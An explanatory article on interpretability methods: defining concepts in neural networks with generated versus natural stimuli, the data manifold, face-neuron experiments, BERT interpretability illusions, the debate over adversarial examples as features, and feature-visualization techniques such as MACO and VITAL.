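# Defining concepts with model-generated stimuli, and whether the definitions hold on natural inputs

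## How a concept is defined with generated stimuli, and what "off-manifold" means

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to work out what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A network passes an input, such as a photograph or a text, through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers are unlabelled, so to find out what one stands for, researchers feed inputs to the network and record how that number changes. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, traces this method to the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex. A cell that fired at edges became known as an edge detector, and the images that excited it as its preferred stimuli.

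Hubel and Wiesel had to choose their images by hand, but interpretability researchers can use a model to generate stimuli, such as an image optimised to excite one part of a network, a picture from an image generator, or a story from a language model. These inputs are easy to produce and control, but they can differ from anything the network normally receives. The central question is therefore whether a definition made from one kind of input still picks out the concept on another.

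### Units, activations and directions

The smallest part of a network that researchers usually study is a unit, which is a single neuron or channel. (In an image network, a channel is a group of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in the image.) A unit's output for a given input is a number called its activation. "Activation" also refers to the whole list of numbers that a layer produces. A list of *m* numbers is a vector, which is a point in an *m*-dimensional "activation space".

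A stimulus is any input shown to a network to see how its activations respond. Generated stimuli are produced by a model, while natural inputs come from the data the network is built to handle, such as photographs, human-written text and real conversations.

Interpreting a network one unit at a time often fails because many units respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* (2017), for example, shows a unit that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. Researchers therefore also study directions in activation space, where each unit is an axis and a combination of units is a vector between the axes. A concept direction is a vector that researchers take to represent a concept. To score an input *x*, they project its activation *a(x)* onto the direction *v*. If *v* has length one, the score is the dot product *a(x) · v*. They treat a high score as a sign of the concept.

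Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish "reverse engineering", which starts from a component of the network and looks for its role, from "concept-based interpretability", which starts from a concept and looks for the component that matches it. Researchers mostly use optimised images for reverse engineering, and generated pictures and stories to look for a concept named in advance.

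### Examples in place of words

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed defining a concept by a set of examples, since a verbal definition can't be compared directly with a network's activations. To define "striped", the analyst gathers photographs of striped objects and a second set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. The vector perpendicular to that boundary is the concept direction, which the paper calls the concept activation vector. The concept need not be one of the network's own labels, and in some of the paper's experiments 30 images from a search engine were enough.

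A simpler recipe leaves out the classifier. The difference of means is the average activation on examples of the concept minus the average on other examples:

*v* = mean of *a(x)* over the examples − mean of *a(y)* over the counterexamples

If the average over striped photographs is (3, 1) and the average over random photographs is (1, 1), the direction is their difference, (2, 0), so only the first unit contributes to it.

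Any two sets of inputs will yield a direction, but that direction may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues note that even a randomly chosen set of images produces a vector, so they repeat the training, typically 500 times, and keep only the concepts that give consistent results. This guards against chance results, but not against examples that consistently share something besides the concept. When they ranked pictures of stripes by a direction learned from photographs of CEOs, the top three were pinstripes, which may reflect the suits and ties in the photographs. A definition by examples includes whatever the examples have in common and the counterexamples lack, whether or not the analyst intended it.

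A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a concept, like the one that separates striped from random photographs. Researchers often grade probes by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to Guiding the Management of Heart Failure Patients*, a review of medical prediction models, treats 0.7 to 0.8 as acceptable and anything above 0.9 as outstanding. AUROC depends on the positive and negative examples used, so the same probe can reach 0.99 on generated stories and fall close to 0.5 on real conversations.

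Even a perfect probe shows only that a concept and an activation occur together. To test whether a direction *v* affects behaviour, researchers use steering. They add a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model runs, replacing *a* with *a + λv*, and observe how the output changes.

### Where generated stimuli come from

Optimisation uses the network itself to generate an image. It computes whether a small increase in each pixel would raise a unit's activation, then adjusts all the pixels accordingly. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes this step as *x ← x + η ∂f/∂x*, where *f* is the unit's activation and *η* is the step size. Many such steps turn random noise into an image that strongly activates the unit, called a feature visualization. *Feature Visualization* applies this method to GoogLeNet, an image classifier. For one unit, the first optimised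 image suggested the tops of dogs' heads and further images suggested fur, while the photographs that activated the unit included a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

The main advantage of optimising an image to excite a unit is that it can separate what excites the unit from whatever usually appears beside it. Searching a large collection of photographs is simpler, but photographs mix the two, and the collection may lack the most informative images.

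Researchers can generate example images of a concept instead of collecting them. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) inserted the word "striped" into a fixed prompt, generated 200 images with each of three text-to-image models, and computed concept directions from them as one would from photographs. They did the same for 40 other concepts.

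Language models can likewise generate text stimuli. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, such as desperation. They then derived a direction for each emotion from the same model's activations on the stories.

### The data manifold

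A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and so a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Nearly all of that space is noise, so choosing every pixel at random will practically never produce a recognisable picture. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) gives this as one reason to think that natural images fill only a thin region of the space. The other reason is that each natural image has close neighbours, which one can reach by changing its contrast or brightness a little.

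The manifold hypothesis holds that natural data lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, just as the Earth's surface is two-dimensional but sits in three-dimensional space. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) cites an estimate of 25 to 40 dimensions. The surface is also curved, so a point halfway between two points on the manifold can lie off it. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) notes, for example, that the pixel-by-pixel average of two natural images is not a natural image.

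How literally to take the term "manifold" is open to dispute. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) argues that people in machine learning often misuse it, since nothing guarantees that real data have the properties mathematicians require of a manifold. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, 2022) found that common image datasets look more like several disconnected surfaces than a single one, some with more dimensions than others. Text fits the definition even less well, because it consists of discrete symbols and no smooth path leads from one sentence to another.

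In the loose sense that interpretability researchers mostly need, an input or activation is off-manifold if it lies away from the thin region that natural ones occupy. "Off-distribution" is a weaker, relative term meaning rare or absent in a stated reference distribution. A photograph of a zebra in a kitchen is off-distribution for a collection of safari pictures, but it lies on the manifold of photographs because a camera could take it.

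### Strange inputs, generator's habits and unreachable activations

People tend to call a stimulus "unnatural" or "off-manifold" in three largely unrelated situations, which need different checks.

Some inputs would never come from a camera or a writer. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that the space of images may contain "fooling" inputs, which excite a unit without resembling natural images. Optimisation finds them readily. According to *Feature Visualization*, optimising without constraints produces "a kind of neural network optical illusion", full of noise and fine repeating patterns. Adversarial examples, which are closely related, are inputs changed slightly and deliberately to make a network misjudge them. In a well-known case, a network labelled a picture of a school bus "ostrich" after a change too small to matter to a person. An adversarial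 example stays very near a real photograph, while an optimised image can end up far from any real photograph.

A generated story, by contrast, may look ordinary and still carry its generator's stylistic patterns. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models and trained a classifier to identify which model had written each answer. It was right 97.1% of the time on new answers, against 20% for guessing. That experiment did not include human writing, but *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares models with people and describes "stylistic attractors", patterns toward which most language models drift. Such text is off-distribution relative to human writing, though a person could have written any single piece of it. How much this distorts the concept direction depends on the counterexamples.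 If one model wrote both the examples and the counterexamples in the same style, subtracting one mean from the other removes most of that style. If the examples are generated and the counterexamples are natural, the generator's style becomes part of the concept direction.

An activation can also be unnatural when the input is natural. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call an altered activation divergent if it falls outside the set of activations that natural inputs of the intended class produce. This can happen even if each of its coordinates is within its natural range. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius *r* around the origin. The points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) are both on the edge of the disc, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (*r*,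 *r*), which is about 1.41*r* from the origin and therefore outside the disc.

This problem is especially acute with steering. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that, under assumptions they consider realistic, a steered activation almost surely equals none that any prompt produces. A model with a limited context window accepts only finitely many prompts, so the activations that prompts can produce are separate points, and a shifted activation would land exactly on another only by coincidence. Because the theorem concerns only exact equality, it applies to tiny shifts as well as huge ones and doesn't establish how far steering moves activations from natural ones. Some departures also make no difference to the model's computation. Grant and colleagues give the example of adding a change *v* to an activation *h* when the next layer's weights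 *W* map *v* to zero. Then *W(h + v) = Wh*, so the layer's computation is unchanged.

An optimised image does not belong in this last category, however bizarre it looks, because the image is itself an input that produces those activations.

### A toy unit in a square

A network with two inputs shows how a strange stimulus can lead to a wrong definition. Let the inputs *x₁* and *x₂* each range from 0 to 1, so that all possible inputs fill a square. Natural inputs occupy a thin strip along the bottom, where *x₂* is below 0.1. One unit computes

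*f = x₁ + 5 · max(0, x₂ − 0.5)*

On natural inputs the second term is always zero, so the unit's output is *x₁* and its maximum is 1. Over the whole square the maximum is 3.5, at the corner where both inputs equal 1, and 2.5 of that comes from the second term.

Whether gradient ascent finds the corner depends on where it starts:

| Start (*x₁*, *x₂*) | Gradient at the start | End point | Output at the end |
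|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.05), natural | (1, 0) | (1, 0.05) | 1 |
| (0.3, 0.45), not natural | (1, 0) | (1, 0.45) | 1 |
| (0.3, 0.6), not natural | (1, 5) | (1, 1) | 3.5 |

Below *x₂* = 0.5 the gradient has no upward component, so the search moves to the right-hand edge and stops there. Above that line the search climbs steeply to the corner. It succeeds about half the time from a random point in the square, but never from a natural input. Real units have the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* notes that maximizing a unit's activation is in general a non-convex problem, and that gradient ascent can be expected to find only a local maximum.

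Suppose an analyst finds the corner, sees that *x₂* supplies most of the output, and concludes that the unit detects *x₂*. If the two inputs vary independently in the natural strip, using *x₂* to predict which natural inputs excite the unit gives an AUROC of 0.5. A colleague who looks only at natural inputs will conclude that the unit detects *x₁*. Predicting the output from *x₁* alone is exactly right in the strip, but gives values that are too low by as much as 2.5 at the top of the square.

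The term in *x₂* is a simple case of what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations and starts to influence behaviour under an intervention. In the toy unit, an unusual input is enough to activate it. The gap between 3.5 and 1 is modest compared with those in real networks. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports that optimised images almost always produced activations about ten times as large as natural images did. Stopping the optimisation early brought the activations down to natural levels but did not make the images look more natural. Likewise, the toy unit outputs exactly 1, its natural maximum, at (0.5, 0.6), which is well outside the strip.

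## Deciding which inputs the definition must cover

A definition of what a unit stands for relates the unit's activation *f(x)* to a score *g(x)* for how strongly the concept is present in the input *x*, such as how much an image looks like a face. The definition holds over a set of inputs *S* if *g* predicts *f* for the inputs in *S*. So before choosing stimuli, the analyst has to decide whether *S* contains every input the network can accept or only natural ones.

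Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, observe that every theory must settle what counts as the phenomenon and what counts as noise, and that AI researchers often do so implicitly. For example, optimising an image with no constraints implies that the definition must cover all possible inputs, while looking through the photographs that most activate a unit implies that it need only cover natural ones.

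### The case for covering every possible input

Photographs can leave several definitions equally plausible, because the features that cause a unit to respond appear alongside features that are only correlated with them. Suppose that *x₁* measures how clearly an image shows a pair of eyes, *x₂* measures how clearly it shows a body, and the two are equal in every photograph. Three units that compute *x₁*, *x₂* and *(x₁ + x₂)/2* will then give identical outputs on every photograph, so more photographs cannot tell them apart. An image of eyes without a body (*x₁* = 1, *x₂* = 0) can, because the units' outputs are then 1, 0 and 0.5.

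Optimisation can find such an image without anyone thinking of it first. For the unit that computes *x₁*, adding a body does not raise the activation, so a search that starts from a blank image will add eyes and leave the body out. *Feature Visualization* gives this as a reason for optimising images. It is less certain that people can then identify the cause of the activation from the image. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* concludes that they do this less well than researchers had thought.

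The clearest demonstration that natural images can suggest the wrong concept comes from neuroscience. Some cells in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a region that handles object recognition, fire more for faces than for other objects, so neuroscientists call them "face neurons". Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, tested whether "face" describes what drives these cells. They showed a monkey images from a generative network while recording from a cell, and a search algorithm used the cell's firing to choose the next images. The generator was not restricted to realistic objects. The resulting images excited face neurons about as strongly as photographs of faces did. One cell fired at 26 spikes per second above its background rate for human faces and at 64 above it for the images evolved for that cell.

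The researchers then asked people whether each image contained a face:

| Images | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% |
| Face photographs redrawn by the same generator | 84% |
| Images evolved for face neurons | 19% |
| Images evolved for other neurons | 11% |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% |

The redrawn photographs show that the generator's unrealistic style accounts for little of the drop. On natural images, the word "face" describes what face neurons respond to reasonably well. People's ratings of how face-like each photograph was correlated with the neurons' firing (0.44 on average). The evolved images did not fit this pattern, because they produced some of the highest firing rates but had an average rating of only 1.6 out of 5. Bardon and colleagues conclude that the cells respond to visual features that tend to occur in faces. But the cells belonged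 to monkeys and the raters were human, so a monkey might see a face where people do not.

More recent recordings cast some doubt on whether the evolved images fully describe what a cell responds to. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. For each cell they fitted a direction in the activation space of AlexNet, an image classifier, so that projecting an image onto that direction predicted the cell's response. The directions fitted to objects explained none of the variation in responses to faces, and vice versa. The two directions agreed for roughly the first 100 milliseconds after an image appeared. After that, the direction for objects stayed the same but the direction for faces changed, and in 62% of the cells in one face-selective area it clearly reversed along the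 main dimensions.

The cells may process evolved images as objects, though this is only a guess. If they do, those images would show what makes a cell signal "face" but not how it later distinguishes one face from another. A stimulus can isolate a cause of a cell's response without fully explaining what the cell does.

### The case for natural inputs only

The opposing argument is that the inputs a definition must cover depend on its purpose. If an analyst wants to know what a unit contributes to a network's ordinary behavior, only its activations on ordinary inputs matter. A large response to an input that never occurs doesn't affect any output the network produces, and a unit's maximum activation doesn't determine its activations on other inputs.

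In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Every valid training string was properly nested, and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could get every answer right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. To find out which rule each network had learned, the researchers tested it on strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of each but in the wrong order.

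Some of the one-layer networks followed neither rule on these strings, instead calling a string valid if it began with an opening parenthesis and invalid otherwise. They can't have been relying on that rule in the ordinary data, because it misclassifies half of the invalid strings there and all the networks were at least 99% accurate. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the network suppresses it on familiar strings. Defining these networks by their response to the unusual strings would have described a real mechanism, but one with no detectable effect on ordinary inputs.

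Isolating a cause can also remove context that matters in practice. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports that earlier studies, which typically showed objects on their own, generally found that face-selective cells do not respond to bodies. The paper tested such cells in two macaques using complex natural scenes. The cells also responded to places where a face should be, given the position of a body, even if something else was there.

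### Natural inputs are not a single set

A definition restricted to natural inputs must still specify which natural inputs it covers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, a language model from Google. They used three datasets, and each on its own would have supported a confident but different definition. The top sentences in a set of questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those in Wikipedia passages described historical events and opened with a date, and those in a collection of novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

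To see how common this was, the team gave annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them whether these were the top sentences for some direction or chosen at random. Two annotators judged each set. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, against 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. But the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Random directions in activation space produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%), so a striking pattern among the top sentences is poor evidence that the model uses the direction for anything.

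Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. Sentences from the four datasets occupy largely separate regions, and similar sentences lie close together within each region. The sentences farthest along any direction in one region therefore tend to resemble each other, but the same direction leads to a different cluster in another region. Annotators' readiness to see patterns adds to the effect.

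The team distinguishes "dataset-level" concept directions, which have a meaning only in the region one dataset occupies, from "global" ones, which have the same meaning everywhere. To look for global directions, they sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common across the groups. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four. Chance alone would produce the pattern for 1.7% of pairs in a single dataset and for fewer in all four, so the 1.9% is strong evidence that some global directions exist. These directions tended to involve very common words such as "can", "is" and "are", unlike a concept such as "songs".

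Natural inputs can be extreme too. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest accounted for 48% of all top activations. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed those sentences, so outliers are not its only source.

The obvious remedy is to use several datasets and keep only the definitions that hold on all of them. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly does this by drawing its examples from the Pile, a large collection assembled from many smaller datasets. The top examples for each neuron it studied came from at least two of those datasets. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

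### What adversarial examples reveal about natural images

The case for natural inputs depends on the assumption that a network's response to strange stimuli has little to do with how it processes ordinary ones. Adversarial examples can test this assumption directly, because the change that causes the network's error is strange to people and usually invisible to them. If the change only exploits a malfunction, a second network trained on these examples should learn nothing useful from it.

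Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, begin by defining a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[*y · f(x)*] > 0

It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an adversary has made the worst small change *δ* to each image:

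E[min over *δ* of *y · f(x + δ)*] > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. For example, if *y · f(x)* averages 0.3 on unmodified images and an invisible change can lower it by 0.5, the average under attack is −0.2, so the feature becomes misleading.

The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the photographs.
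2. Choose a wrong target class for each training photograph and change the pixels slightly until the classifier assigns the photograph to that class.
3. Replace the true label with the target class, so that a person would consider the label simply mistaken.
4. Train a new classifier on these images alone and test it on unmodified photographs with their true labels.

In one version, the researchers picked the target class at random. The new classifier classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a normally trained classifier and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the new classifier reached 87.9% and the normally trained one 96.6%.

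A second version, which gives stronger evidence, used a fixed rule to relabel each class as the next one, so pictures of dogs were labelled "frog" and pictures of deer were labelled "dog". A classifier that learned from the visible content would label dogs as frogs and score close to zero on the test. The new classifier scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet. It could have learned to recognise real dogs only from the small changes that had made the first classifier label pictures of deer as "dog".

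One objection was that the relabelled images might teach the second classifier to copy the first, as a student network copies a teacher's answers. In their reply to *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Ilyas and colleagues point out that the experiment works even when the second network has a different architecture, so it can't be copying the first one's weights. Only features could pass between them, and those features would help on real photographs only if the photographs contained them. This seems right, and it means that a network can classify natural images partly by features that people can't see.

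Ilyas and colleagues argue that constraining optimised images to look natural hides features the network relies on, and that as long as the network relies on those features, explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist input changes designed to fool it, tends to make its gradients look more meaningful, but it produces a different network.

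### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that the result depends on how one finds the adversarial examples. The proposed explanation is that an ordinary attack changes an image in two directions at once. One runs along the manifold of natural images and carries features of the target class, such as the blue background that usually surrounds a plane. The other points off the manifold and is essentially random.

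To remove the informative part, Nakkiran trained ten more classifiers of the same kind from different random starting weights. The attack then searched for changes that made the original classifier output the target class while the other ten still output the true one. It still fooled the original classifier 98.6% of the time, but the same images fooled a newly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for images from an ordinary attack.

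When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, the new classifier scored 2.5% on unmodified photographs, compared with 23.7% when the images came from an ordinary attack of the same strength. It had instead learned the visible content, and scored 75.9% on test photographs relabelled by the same shift, so that "frog" was the correct label for a dog.

A toy problem in the same reply shows how this kind of weakness can arise even when the data contain no fragile features. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand very large changes to such images. Nakkiran trained a large network until it had memorised the wrong labels. Its answer then changed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart.

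Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples exploit useful features. They said the new result supported their account of why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If two networks learn the same fragile features from the same data, an attack that fools one should also fool the other.

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold. When they restricted the search to the manifold, they found other adversarial examples that behaved like ordinary classification errors, and training on these improved accuracy on unmodified images. This is compatible with Nakkiran's explanation, since a change can move an image off the manifold and still have a component along it. An off-manifold stimulus may therefore contain real information about how a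 network handles natural inputs, but its position alone is not enough to tell whether it does.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both kinds of experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The table gives accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 photographs. The teams used different attack settings, so the fairest comparisons are within a column.

| Training images | Ilyas and colleagues | Nakkiran | Crawford and colleagues |
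|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, true labels | 95.3% | – | 94.1% |
| Ordinary attack, random target | 63.3% | – | 62.0% |
| Ordinary attack, next class as target | 43.7% | 23.7% | 33.4% |
| Non-transferring attack, random target | – | – | 11.3% |
| Non-transferring attack, next class as target | – | 2.5% | 7.8% |

Crawford and colleagues also measured how common each kind is. They trained four copies of the attacked network from different starting weights and recorded how much each adversarial change altered the copies' average output. On their scale, 1 is the typical difference between natural images of the two classes, and a score near 0 means the change affects only the attacked network. When each pixel could change by at most 3/255 of its range, 39.6% of the successful adversarial examples scored below 0.1, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255. Very small changes often exploit quirks of one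 network, while larger ones mostly exploit features that other networks share.

They found another difference that is easy to check. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples still fooled the network, while 85.7% of the non-transferring ones went back to their true class. An analyst could use both checks on a strange optimised image, by showing it to a network trained from another random start and by altering it slightly. Applying them to single units instead of classifiers would take some care, because a second network may have no matching unit.

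Researchers still disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and so are not just artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a really useful feature should also support good general-purpose representations when a network learns from such features alone, and concludes that the fragile features do not meet this standard. Neither paper overturns the original finding that a classifier trained only on these features can recognise unmodified photographs.

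### Matching the inputs to the purpose

A definition meant to explain ordinary behaviour should be tested on natural inputs from several sources. An analyst who predicts that a face neuron will respond to photographs of faces will usually be right, even though the neuron responds to something else that faces contain. Such predictions remain reliable as long as faces and that feature keep occurring together. Generated stimuli can suggest hypotheses, but natural data have to confirm them.

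Predicting behaviour on unusual inputs is different, because the cause and the correlate may not occur together in them. A definition for this purpose has to cover any input the network might plausibly receive. If someone may be trying to fool the network, that includes adversarial examples of every kind, even those that exploit a quirk of that network alone. The definition does not need to cover every possible arrangement of pixels, because nobody will ever send most of them.

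Natural inputs can sometimes also help predict how a model will treat unusual ones. In the parentheses experiment, Li and colleagues looked at attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that determine how much each position in a string draws on the others. Some heads distinguished positions where the nesting rule failed from positions where it held. Li and colleagues identified these heads using only familiar strings, and networks that had one usually applied the nesting rule to the unusual strings. The researchers found a similar link in 79 language models they had trained to turn English statements into questions.

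The heads' roles were less stable than this prediction suggests. One type of head attended to positions that broke the rule or to positions that obeyed it, depending on how the string ended. On the unusual strings, a quarter of these heads consistently did the opposite of what their behaviour on familiar strings implied. Although these heads were a reliable sign of the nesting rule, networks that had them applied the rule better when the researchers disabled the heads' selective attention.

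Disabling attention also lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but changed accuracy on unusual strings substantially, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A causal test on ordinary data can therefore miss a component that matters a great deal on unusual data. The researchers had hundreds of small networks with known rules to compare, whereas someone studying a deployed model usually has only one.

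## Producing an image or text that excites a unit

Activation maximisation is the search for an input that makes a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible. In its usual form, it looks for the input *x* that maximises

*f(x) − λR(x)*

where *f(x)* is the unit's activation, *R(x)* is a penalty that grows as *x* looks less natural, and *λ* sets how heavily the penalty counts. Most research on the method concerns the penalty, or some other constraint that does the same job. Every such constraint builds in an assumption about what natural inputs look like.

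### When the search stops and what it maximises

For an image, the search starts from random noise and follows the gradient of this objective for a fixed number of steps. *Feature Visualization* uses 2,560 steps, but the search may not have found a maximum by then. The article reports that the results kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so the final activation depends partly on how long the search runs.

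The result also depends on which quantity researchers maximise. For a class such as "dog", they can maximise either the network's raw score for the class, called a logit, or the probability that the network computes from all the classes' logits. The easiest way to raise the probability is often to lower the other classes' logits, which reveals little about dogs. *Feature Visualization* found that maximising logits gives better pictures.

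### Why an unconstrained search ends in noise

Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a colour picture, and its weights have an average size of 0.01. Raising each number by 0.01 where its weight is positive and lowering it by 0.01 where its weight is negative increases the activation by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. If the numbers run from 0 to 1, a person would hardly notice the change. The pattern of changes follows the signs of the weights pixel by pixel, so it looks like noise when amplified. Real units are not linear, but similar arithmetic applies to small changes.

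The network's architecture also adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient. Many image networks apply their filters only at every second position, or merge neighbouring values into one, so some pixels influence the activation through more routes than the pixels beside them. *Feature Visualization* describes this as an important part of the explanation, but not all of it.

### Constraints written by hand

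The oldest remedy is to penalise high frequencies, meaning brightness that varies rapidly from pixel to pixel. One such penalty, total variation, adds up the sizes of the differences between neighbouring pixels. The row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has a total variation of 4, while 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. The assumption is that neighbouring pixels in natural images are usually alike, but they differ at the edges of objects, so the penalty also discourages real edges. Blurring the image at every step has the same drawback, though some filters blur flat areas and preserve edges.

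Another remedy is to move the image slightly before each gradient step. *Feature Visualization* shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and then shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. Fine patterns that excite the unit only when they line up exactly with the network's filters then add little to its activation. The method assumes that small movements don't change what an image shows. This is true of most objects, but the method would work poorly for a unit that responds to something at an exact position.

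The search can also adjust an image's Fourier transform instead of its pixels. The transform describes the image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). Natural images have most of their energy in low-frequency waves, which carry broad shapes. *Feature Visualization* rescales the waves to have equal energy and searches in those coordinates, so a step of a given size changes broad shapes more than fine grain. This doesn't move the maxima, but it changes the path of the search and therefore which local maximum it reaches.

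These methods worked well on the networks of 2017 but less well on later ones. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) visualized all 1,000 ImageNet classes of a vision transformer, a more recent type of image network. Even with Fourier coordinates, the images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs.

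The MACO method sets each wave's magnitude to its average over a collection of photographs and lets the search change only the phases, because people recognise objects mainly by phase. It also needs only two random alterations, added noise and cropping. The fixed magnitudes replace a penalty whose strength someone has to tune, and they give every image the average photograph's mix of coarse and fine detail. Individual photographs do not match that average exactly, since a picture of gravel has more fine detail than a picture of fog.

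Fel and colleagues then removed parts of the method one after another, including a transparency mask that hides areas the search barely affected. The distance column shows how far the images are from real photographs of the class in the network's activations.

| Version | Logit of the class | Distance from photographs |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 5.1 | 572 |
| Without the mask | 5.1 | 618 |
| Also without crops | 8.2 | 680 |
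| Also without noise | 11.7 | 707 |
| Fourier coordinates with random movements | 3.2 | 673 |
| Fourier coordinates alone | 12.4 | 736 |

Loosening the constraints in either method raises the activation and makes the images less like photographs. But MACO produces a higher logit than the Fourier method with random movements, and its images are also closer to photographs.

MACO's images also transfer better to other networks. When images optimised for one network, ResNetV2, were shown to another, VGG16, it recognised 90% of MACO's images but only 20% of the Fourier method's. This suggests that MACO's images depend less on the quirks of a single network.

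The team tested whether the images help people by giving 174 participants a task adapted from *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Participants saw visualizations for a unit, then two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and picked the copy they thought would excite the unit more. Those who had seen MACO's images chose correctly more often than those who had seen the Fourier images, which gave no detectable advantage over seeing no visualization.

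### Matching the activations of real photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of about 50 reference images, rather than maximising the unit's activation. The reference images represent what the unit responds to. For a class, they are random photographs of that class, and for a unit inside the network, they are the small patches of photographs that excite it most.

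The method compares two distributions by sorting them. Suppose a channel produces the activations 9, 1, 8 and 7 at four positions of the generated image, and 0, 2, 9 and 1 at four positions of a photograph. The largest generated value is matched to the photograph's largest, the second largest to its second largest, and so on, so the targets for the four generated positions are 9, 0, 2 and 1. The mean squared difference is (0 + 1 + 36 + 36) / 4 = 18.25. Nearly all of it comes from the 8 and the 7, because the channel's pattern appears strongly in three places in the generated image but in only one in the photograph. Ordinary activation maximisation rewards this kind of repetition.

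Grass may appear behind most of the animals that excite an ear detector, and matching the activations it causes would add grass to the generated image. For units inside the network, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response.

The main comparison tested whether the visualized network, a ResNet50, assigns each image to the intended class, and whether CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions, does too. DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses statistics of the network's activations.

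| Images | Correct according to ResNet50 | Correct according to CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| Fourier coordinates | 21.3% | 6.7% |

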